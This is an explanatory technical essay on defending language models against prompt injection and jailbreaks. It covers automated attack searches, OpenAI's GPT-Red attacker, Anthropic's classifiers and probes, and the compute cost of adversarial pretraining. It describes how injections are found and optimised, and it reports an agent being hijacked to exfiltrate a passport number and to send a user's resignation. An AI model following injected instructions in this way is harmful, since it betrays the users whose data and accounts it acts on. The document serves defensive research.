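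The team used three automated search methods. In two of them, TAP and Actor-Critic, language models write and revise the instruction in ordinary language. The third, Beam Search, adds random tokens and keeps those that make success more likely. In every setting, at least one method found a text that worked in more than 70% of the test conversations with an undefended Gemini 2.0. A highly successful text cost less than $10 to create.

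To make training data, Shi and colleagues wrote conversations involving many tools and kinds of private information. They then added attacks, using a language model to write many thousands of variants of the successful ones found with the three search methods. To get examples of correct behaviour, they ran the model again with a warning in the prompt not to reveal private information, and kept the responses in which it ignored the attack and did what the user had asked. Because these responses came from the model itself, training on them was less likely to damage its other abilities.

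Google DeepMind fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on these examples and also used reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour and needs no reference answers. All the attacks were text that someone could send, unlike the changes to embeddings and hidden layers in continuous and latent adversarial training.

The table gives the success rate of the best text each method found for stealing a passport number. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool. Both models are Flash versions, and neither had external defences.

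| Tool | Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47%, by which they mean percentage points, averaged across the six rows. But an attacker would choose the method that works best, and TAP still succeeded in more than half of the email conversations and nearly all of the calendar ones. The training protected well against attacks that used random tokens, even with the unfamiliar tool, but much less well against those that used ordinary language.

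Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater ability may have offset part of the effect of adversarial training, since a model that follows instructions better can also be easier to hijack. The comparison can't separate these two effects, because the models differ in many other ways.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Before running these searches on Gemini 2.5, Shi and colleagues tested it on 1,799 prompts containing attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0. The attacks' success rate was 92% on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. They say they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had relied on this test alone.

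They found a similar problem with eight defences that leave the model's weights unchanged, such as filters and extra instructions. In 16 of 24 combinations of defence and attack, optimising the attack against the defended model worked at least as well as reusing one made for the undefended model. In the other eight it worked less well, possibly because the defence gave the search poor feedback without removing the vulnerability. This resembles gradient masking in image classifiers, so the 0% for Beam Search does not prove that no such attack exists.

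The tests also used the same search methods as the training. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't quantify the protection against unknown attacks, and they recommend adversarial training only as one layer of defence.

Adding the warning about private information to the prompt, one of the simplest layers of defense, worked better than the training. It reduced TAP's success rate against Gemini 2.0 with the calendar tool from 100% to 10.8%. The rate against Gemini 2.5 with the same warning was only slightly lower, at 6.2%. However, the warning could also stop the model from sharing information when the user wants it to, and Shi and colleagues suspect that it works less well against multi-step attacks.

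Gemini's developers dispute the common belief that adversarial training always makes a model less useful. Their adversarially trained Gemini 2.5 Flash preview scored 1392 on LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's preferences between answers, which matched other top models when it launched. But they give no score for the same model without adversarial training, so the size of any loss is unknown.

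Google DeepMind doesn't disclose the training compute either. Finding the attacks probably took little of it, since the searches on Gemini 2.0 in the table used between 540 and about 125,000 queries each. If a developer ran 100 searches with 10,000 queries each and 2,000 tokens per query, a model with N parameters would need about 4 × 10⁹ × N operations. Pretraining the same model on 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10¹³ × N operations, or 15,000 times as many.

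### OpenAI's trained attackers

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI trains a language model to attack the agent built into its Atlas browser. The attacker is trained by reinforcement learning, which suits attacks whose success becomes clear only after many steps. It can first try an injection in a simulator, which runs the browser agent and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the injection, several times if necessary. This gives it an advantage over outside attackers, who don't see the agent's full reasoning.

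This attacker found injections that led the agent through tens or hundreds of harmful steps. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI then trained the agent mainly on attacks that still worked, and released the new version to all Atlas users. It did not publish success rates or compute figures for this training. It said prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

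OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes a larger system, in which an attacker model, GPT-Red, trains at the same time as a varied group of defender models. GPT-Red gets a reward for a successful attack, and a defender gets one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task, so a defender that refused everything would not be rewarded. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks. This has the same structure as the min-max problem in adversarial training of image classifiers, except that a trained model generates the attacks instead of PGD.

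OpenAI trained GPT-Red with about as much compute as some of its largest post-training runs, but did not give a figure in FLOP. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, 2026) calls this the largest documented training run for language model safety. A developer can use the same attacker to train several models, which spreads the compute across them. OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, and had used weaker predecessors on each production model since GPT-5.3.

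In a test against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found successful attacks in 84% of the scenarios, while human testers found them in 13%. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was trained against GPT-Red, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that 3.77% of indirect injections succeeded. OpenAI reports no loss of ordinary ability.

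OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) discloses that Astra's training continued this approach, but its section on prompt injection gives no compute figures. In OpenAI's test, the success rate of indirect attacks fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for Astra, an 18-fold reduction. The reduction was smaller in a separate test by the security company Gray Swan, which used 1,810 attacks. With 15 attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against Astra with its safeguards on, a threefold reduction.

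The two tests count success differently, but the smaller gain on Gray Swan's attacks suggests that some of the robustness is specific to attacks like GPT-Red's.

Producing more attacks may not solve this problem. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more injections made agents easier to hijack. A large collection may contain the same attack many times.

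### Anthropic's browser agents

In November 2025, Anthropic said it trains its Claude models against prompt injections by placing them in simulated web pages during reinforcement learning and rewarding the models for recognising them and refusing to comply. It also uses classifiers to scan untrusted content and human experts to look for new attacks. Anthropic said human researchers consistently found more creative attacks than automated systems did, whereas OpenAI's automated attacker did better in OpenAI's 2026 comparison.

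Anthropic tested its browser extension against an adaptive attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

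Better safeguards reduced the success rate much more than changing the model did. The table doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because the models also differ in other ways. Anthropic gives no compute figures for that training.

An attacker who keeps trying can succeed even when each attack has a low success rate. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test of Opus 4.5 with particularly strong attacks, in which the success rate was 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed more than 99% of the time. The observed 63% suggests that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others.

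Attack success also depends on the setting. VentureBeat, citing the February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6, reports that an attack on a coding agent without safeguards failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface, a series of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

The results for Opus 5, released in July 2026, are much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection, the biggest security flaw* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, though with a sample of that size the true rate could still be about 2%. In a Gray Swan test with 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Astra's rate was 8.5%, but its test may have used different attacks and safeguards.

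Google's later progress is harder to judge. A comparison by VentureBeat lists no published prompt-injection test for the Gemini 3 models.

### Classifiers that screen inputs and outputs

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and put separate classifiers around it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) describes classifiers designed to stop universal jailbreaks, which are attack methods that work on many different harmful requests. Developers write a list of rules, or constitution, that describes forbidden and permitted content, and use it to generate training examples for the classifiers. One classifier reads the user's input. Another reads the answer as the model produces it and can stop it partway through. The input classifier also catches attempts to get around the output classifier.

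The 2025 system added 23.7% to the compute for running the model and increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes three changes. The classifiers read each answer together with the conversation, because an answer can look harmless on its own. A lightweight classifier screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that uses more compute. The third change adds linear probes, which classify vectors the model has already computed. A probe on a vector of 8,192 numbers takes about 16,000 operations per token, compared with about 140 billion for a model with 70 billion parameters.

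The system used one fortieth of the compute of the baseline, a single classifier that reads every exchange in full. If the first stage took no compute, this would mean sending one exchange in 40 to the more compute-intensive classifier. The system refused 0.05% of real traffic. This rate isn't comparable with the over-refusal rates of adversarially trained chat models, because researchers measured those on requests chosen to look risky.

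In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got the model to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would. An attack that worked on only some of the questions would not count as a failure of the defense. The classifiers cover only content that the constitution describes. They would not necessarily stop an agent from forwarding a private email, because neither the request nor the email has to contain anything forbidden.

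For that problem, Anthropic uses different probes, which scan the web content an agent reads for injections. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* explains that when a probe detects a likely attack, Claude receives a warning to treat the content with suspicion and check with the user if necessary. The system also verifies actions before they run, so it may catch an injection that the probes miss.

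### Longer reasoning at run time

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can let them write more. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this makes them more robust to attack, using OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini without any adversarial training for the tasks. More reasoning made most attacks less successful, and in many cases the success rate fell towards zero. There were important exceptions, and some new attacks targeted the reasoning itself.

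Outside OpenAI, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that more reasoning can also make smaller open models, such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, more robust. But when an attacker could see the intermediate steps, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. A longer chain of reasoning gives a model more chances to write something harmful, even if its final answer is a refusal.

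Reasoning also can't fully replace training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra run-time compute helps more when the model is already robust, and that even light fine-tuning on attacked data increases the benefit.

Independent tests of commercial models also suggest that reasoning helps, but that many attacks still succeed. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 models in conversations where the attacker rephrased requests and built up to them gradually. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, turning on reasoning in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast reduced the attack success rate from 88.3% to 43.5%. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) adds that no public benchmark or model card that Cisco reviewed reported such differences between settings.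 Models that resisted single prompts well did worse in these conversations, with the attack success rate rising from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 3.6% to 16.2% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Longer reasoning takes no training compute, but it adds compute to every answer. For a model with seven billion parameters, writing 4,500 extra tokens takes about 6 × 10¹³ FLOP. After roughly 20,000 answers, which a popular chat service would reach very quickly, the total exceeds the compute used for the entire CAT fine-tuning run of Xhonneux and colleagues.

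## What robust pretraining of a large language model would cost

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have described defences that they add after pretraining or at run time. Researchers often assume that making pretraining robust would take too much compute. He et al. write that scaling adversarial training to modern language models is "computationally infeasible", and Zhang, Birrell et al. (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, say that existing approaches take a lot of compute and are difficult to scale. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a good model for checking this assumption, because its parameter count, number of training tokens and GPU-hours are public.

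*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a model with 405 billion parameters trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, training it takes 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the total Meta reports. Meta puts the training time at 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours, equivalent to running 16,384 GPUs continuously for 78 days. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the training would cost about $62 million.

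These totals imply an average of 341 trillion operations per second on each GPU. Meta measured 380 to 430 trillion while the program was running. Interruptions or work outside the main run may explain the difference. The estimates below come from multiplying Meta's totals by the extra work each method requires, not from measurements.

### Gradient attacks on every text

A developer could attack the token embeddings of every training text with K gradient steps and train on the result. One backward pass gives the gradients for all the embeddings in a text, so each step can alter the whole text at once, and the factor for image classifiers, (2K + 3)/3, also applies here. That factor assumes ordinary training takes three units, which fits this model because Meta's program did not need to repeat forward passes to save memory on texts of 8,192 tokens.

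| Attack steps | Factor | Training compute (FLOP) | GPU-hours | Days on 16,384 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 31 million | 78 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 6.3 × 10²⁵ | 51 million | 131 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 93 million | 235 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 2.9 × 10²⁶ | 236 million | 601 |

Training Llama with even ten steps would take less compute than some developers have already used on one model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI training runs, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4. Multiplying that total by the same factors gives 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP for one step, 1.5 × 10²⁷ for three and 3.8 × 10²⁷ for ten. At Llama's average speed, the ten-step version would take about 3.1 billion GPU-hours, or 21 months on 200,000 H100s. These estimates are rough because part of Grok 4's training was reinforcement learning, in which the model also generates text.

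Some newer models would need much less compute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of the network. It uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). For such models, *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, counts only the active parameters in the 6ND rule. By that count, training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Ten-step adversarial pretraining would raise this to 7.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about twice the ordinary training compute of Llama 3.1 405B.

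The compute needed for robust pretraining could instead train a larger model. Meta used 7.0 million GPU-hours to train the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Pretraining that version against a five-step attack would take about 30 million GPU-hours, nearly as many as Meta used for ordinary training of the 405-billion-parameter version. The larger model scores 73.3% on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, and the smaller one scores 66.4%. With a fixed compute budget, a developer who chose five-step training would therefore give up about seven points on this test, plus any accuracy lost to adversarial training itself.

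Free adversarial training might avoid most of the extra compute. *Large-Scale Adversarial Training for Vision-and-Language Representation Learning* (Gan, Chen and colleagues, 2020) used it to pretrain models that combine images and text, perturbing the embeddings of both. Free training repeats each batch several times in a row, so with four repetitions Llama's compute would cover 3.9 trillion distinct tokens instead of 15.6 trillion. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, 2023) found that up to four passes over the same text are nearly as useful as new text, but those passes were spread over the whole of training. In image classifiers, many repetitions in a row sharply reduced accuracy.

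### Token search on every text

GCG, the token search used to attack chat models, typically runs for 500 rounds and tests 512 candidates in each. This takes about as much computation per text as 257,000 forward passes, compared with three for training on the text. Running GCG on every text would multiply Llama's training compute by about 86,000, to 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, and take 18,000 years on 16,384 GPUs. For Grok 4, the total would be 4 × 10³¹ FLOP.

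Robust pretraining would remain impractical even with known shortcuts. If the search changed only the last 5% of each text, the program could reuse its calculations for the rest. This would reduce the computation by a factor of up to 20, but still leave it at about 4,300 times that of ordinary pretraining. Continuing unfinished attacks from one update to the next, with five rounds per update as in R2D2, would bring the multiple to about 860, or 184 years on the same GPUs.

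A developer could instead attack only a small sample. Llama's training data would fill about 1.9 billion texts of 8,192 tokens. Running the full search on one in 100,000 of them would add 86% to the training compute and produce 19,000 attacked texts. That is more than the 4,000 attacked prompts in R2D2's fine-tuning run, but those prompts were much shorter and made up a large part of that run's training data. Among 1.9 billion other texts, 19,000 would probably have little effect.

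### Margins and norm limits

A large-margin loss that measures the margin of one randomly chosen prediction per text would add at most a third to Llama's training compute, for a total of up to 41 million GPU-hours. Measuring the margins of all 8,192 predictions in every text would take nearly 1,400 times as much compute as ordinary training, or 42 billion GPU-hours. The sampled version is feasible, but it still needs a useful definition of margin for text.

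Limiting the weights takes far less compute. Consider a weight matrix with d rows and d columns and a batch of B tokens. Multiplying two such matrices takes 2d³ operations. A typical orthogonalising step uses 15 of these products, and training the matrix on the batch takes 6d²B operations, so

$$\frac{\text{orthogonalising}}{\text{training}}=\frac{15\times 2d^3}{6\,d^2B}=\frac{5d}{B}$$

With a width d of 8,192 and a batch B of 4 million tokens, this is about 1%. For Llama 3.1 405B, which has a width of 16,384 and a batch of 16 million tokens, it is 0.5%.

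Mixture-of-experts models have a larger overhead, because each expert matrix processes only some of the tokens. In a model as sparse as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an expert matrix processes about 3% of a batch on average. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), which describes a later model, gives a batch size of 100.6 million tokens. At that batch size and sparsity, an expert matrix would process about 3.1 million tokens per update, and the overhead would be 1.3% with d = 8,192.

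DeepSeek already does this kind of calculation when it trains both models with Muon, which orthogonalises the updates. It reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash trained on 45 trillion tokens of text and images without instability. Applying a similar step to the weights as well would roughly double Muon's small overhead.

DeepSeek-V4 also has a norm limit in its residual connections. The model carries several parallel versions of each token's vector from layer to layer, and a small matrix mixes them. DeepSeek's researchers often saw numerical instability in networks with many layers when this matrix was unrestricted, so they require its entries to be non-negative and every row and column to add up to 1. This limits its spectral norm to 1. Products of such matrices have the same property, so the mixing can't enlarge differences between inputs, however many layers the model has. The whole model doesn't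 get a Lipschitz bound from this, because each layer also adds the output of an attention or expert block that has no such limit.

The main drawback of a Lipschitz bound is lost accuracy. The transformer that Newhouse and colleagues trained with a bound of 10 lost nearly half the baseline's accuracy. The version that matched the baseline needed four times as many tokens, and its bound was too large to give a useful guarantee. If the same multiple applied to Llama 3.1 405B, training would take 62 trillion tokens and 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A large developer could afford that, but the model would still have no useful guarantee.

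### The precedent of ALUM

Microsoft researchers tried adversarial pretraining in 2020. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, introduced a method called ALUM and applied it to BERT, which learns by filling in masked words. Since several words may fit a gap, ALUM penalises changes in the model's own output as well as wrong answers:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\alpha\max_{\delta}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),f_\theta(x)\big)\Big]$$

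Here x is the sequence of token embeddings, y the masked words and f_θ(x) the model's prediction. The second term has the same role as in TRADES, and its weight α was 10 in pretraining. ALUM uses one gradient step and limits the change in each embedding value to 0.00001. Values in BERT's embeddings are typically a few hundredths, so this change is far too small to turn one word into another.

Liu and colleagues pretrained BERT on English Wikipedia for a million steps and used adversarial training (ALUM) only in the second half. They write that an adversarial step takes about 1.5 times longer than an ordinary one. But in roughly the same time, their baseline completed 1.6 million ordinary steps, which implies that an adversarial step took 2.2 times as long. Counting forward and backward passes gives a ratio of up to 2.7, since the loss uses both the original and the perturbed text. The whole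 run took ten days on 16 V100 GPUs, or 3,840 GPU-hours.

The table compares BERT after a million ordinary pretraining steps, BERT after 1.6 million, and ALUM. All three then had ordinary fine-tuning for each task. SQuAD tests reading comprehension and is scored by the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. MNLI and ANLI test whether the model can tell if one statement follows from another. The other scores are accuracies.

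| Test | BERT, 1 million steps | BERT, 1.6 million steps | ALUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 88.5 | 89.6 | 90.8 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 76.5 | 77.8 | 80.2 |
| MNLI | 84.5% | 85.0% | 85.8% |
| SQuAD with misleading sentences | 54.0 | 56.2 | 60.4 |
| ANLI | 47.4% | 47.8% | 50.1% |
| HellaSwag | 39.5% | 40.3% | 44.0% |

ALUM beat the longer ordinary training on every test, so adversarial pretraining gave more benefit for the same training time. The usual result for images is the opposite. One possible reason for the difference is that such small perturbations mainly smooth the model's output without limiting which evidence in the text it can use.

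The last three tests use fixed examples designed to mislead models. Liu and colleagues did not search for inputs that would fool ALUM itself, so these results are weaker evidence of robustness than an attack such as PGD would provide. Even with these fixed examples, misleading sentences still lowered ALUM's SQuAD score by 30.4 points, compared with 33.4 points for the longer-trained BERT.

Continued pretraining with ALUM also helped RoBERTa-large, a similar model already trained on more than ten times as much text. After 100,000 steps, which took seven days on 32 GPUs, its MNLI accuracy rose from 90.2% to 90.9%. The same number of ordinary pretraining steps raised it only to 90.3%. ALUM raised its ANLI accuracy to 57.0%, from the 49.7% an earlier team had measured.

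ALUM's schedule would raise the training time of Llama 3.1 405B by 60%, to about 49 million GPU-hours. The benefits are much less certain to carry over from BERT to a model of this size. BERT has about 110 million parameters, and if every text has 512 tokens, a million ordinary training steps take at most 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 1/400,000 of Llama's training compute. Later work on language models has mostly moved from pretraining to fine-tuning. For example, the 2026 method of Zhang, Birrell and colleagues builds on the embedding attacks in CAT and CAPO and gives more weight to the adversarial examples that the model handles worst.

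### How much text there is

Robust training may also need more text than exists. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that there are about 300 trillion usable tokens of public human-written text (range 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion), already allowing for some repetition. Llama 3.1 405B used about 5% of this stock. According to *ÜberWeb*, the Qwen3 models used 36 trillion tokens, or 12%. A method that needed more than eight times as much text as Qwen3 would therefore exhaust the stock, if the central estimate is right.

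Robust training on CIFAR-10 used far larger multiples of the original data. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 300 million distinct generated images, 6,000 for every real image in the training set. Multiplying Llama's training data by 6,000 gives about 94,000 trillion tokens, roughly 300 times the estimated stock of text.

This multiple is probably too high for language models. Generated images helped largely by preventing memorisation, which is less of a problem for a language model that sees most of its text only once or a few times. Pretraining may also reduce the adversarial data needed later. Howe and colleagues made pretrained classifiers much more robust with only 1,000 attacked texts, and ALUM improved BERT without any additional text.

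Adversarial pretraining might reduce a language model's knowledge of rare subjects even if it improved average performance. In theory, robust learning takes more examples than ordinary learning, and a model may see an obscure fact only a handful of times. ALUM's tests mostly measure reading and reasoning about supplied text, so they would not reveal much of this loss.

A developer could generate more training text, as researchers did with images. Generating a token takes one forward pass, and training on it takes three times as much computation, so a generator the same size as the trained model would add about a third to the compute. In practice the increase would be larger, because GPUs generate text less efficiently than they train on it. The image results suggest that poor generated data would limit robustness however much of it there was.

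If robustness also required more text or a larger model, the increase would multiply the compute needed for the attack. With twice as many parameters and twice as many tokens, ten-step training of a model like Llama 3.1 405B would take 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than twice the estimate for Grok 4. On CIFAR-10, the fitted curve reached human accuracy only at about 10³⁰ FLOP. The formula for attack steps is therefore the most reliable part of the estimate, while the model size and data requirements could change the total by much more.

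### What a developer would get for the compute

He and colleagues use the word "infeasible", which is accurate for a full token search on every pretraining text. The extra compute for one to three gradient steps would be expensive, but the biggest developers could afford it. At $2 per GPU-hour, three steps would add about $123 million to the cost of training Llama 3.1 405B. The main objection is that the extra spending might provide little protection.

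Pretraining teaches a model to continue all kinds of text, including harmful text, so it produces no refusal behavior for adversarial training to make robust. Fine-tuning can train refusal directly. The CAT run described earlier, scaled up to 405 billion parameters, would take about 60 H100-hours at Llama's average speed. A developer could repeat it whenever someone found a new attack, which would be impractical with a pretraining run.

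However, ALUM's improvements survived ordinary fine-tuning, which suggests that a developer could make a base model more stable once and every model built from it would keep some of the benefit. This would matter most for open-weight models, because other people fine-tune them and may not add defences. No comparable experiment shows that resistance to jailbreaks or prompt injection would also survive fine-tuning.

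Robust pretraining is done once, and it might also replace defences that use extra compute every time the model runs. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, three-step adversarial pretraining adds 12 × N × D operations to ordinary training. Running the model takes 2N operations per token, so a defence that adds 23.7%, as Anthropic's 2025 classifiers did, takes about 0.47 × N operations per token. The defence's total compute matches the extra pretraining compute once the model has processed 25 times as many tokens as it was trained on. For Llama 3.1 405B that is 395 trillion tokens, which a service handling 5 trillion a day would process in 79 days.

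The economic case for robust pretraining is weaker when run-time classifiers use less compute. If they add only 1%, the same service would have to run for about five years before adversarial pretraining used less compute than they do, and most developers replace a model sooner than that. This comparison also holds only if adversarial pretraining would make the classifiers unnecessary, which no experiment has shown.

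A developer could also apply adversarial training only near the end of pretraining, as Liu and colleagues did with RoBERTa. Ten-step adversarial training on 40 billion tokens would take about 600,000 GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, roughly 2% of the original total. A typical adversarial fine-tuning run uses hundreds of times fewer tokens.

Testing whether any of this works would take much less compute. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) studies a different idea, adding alignment data from the start of pretraining, but reports the compute used for experiments at a useful size. Ordinary pretraining of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens took 790 GPU-hours on GH200s, which are similar to H100s. The same run would take about 2,400 GPU-hours with three attack steps and about 6,100 with ten. The ten-step run would use 0.02% of the GPU-hours that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

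Developers already use small training runs to plan large models. Meta predicted the best size for Llama 3.1 405B from runs of at most 10²² FLOP. Adding ten attack steps to the largest of these runs would take only 0.2% of the final model's compute. But results from small models can fail to hold for large ones. Meta found that a final training phase on high-quality mathematics and code improved the 8-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 24%, but had a negligible effect on the 405-billion-parameter model. A developer would therefore have to repeat an adversarial pretraining trial at several sizes before relying on the result for a very large model.
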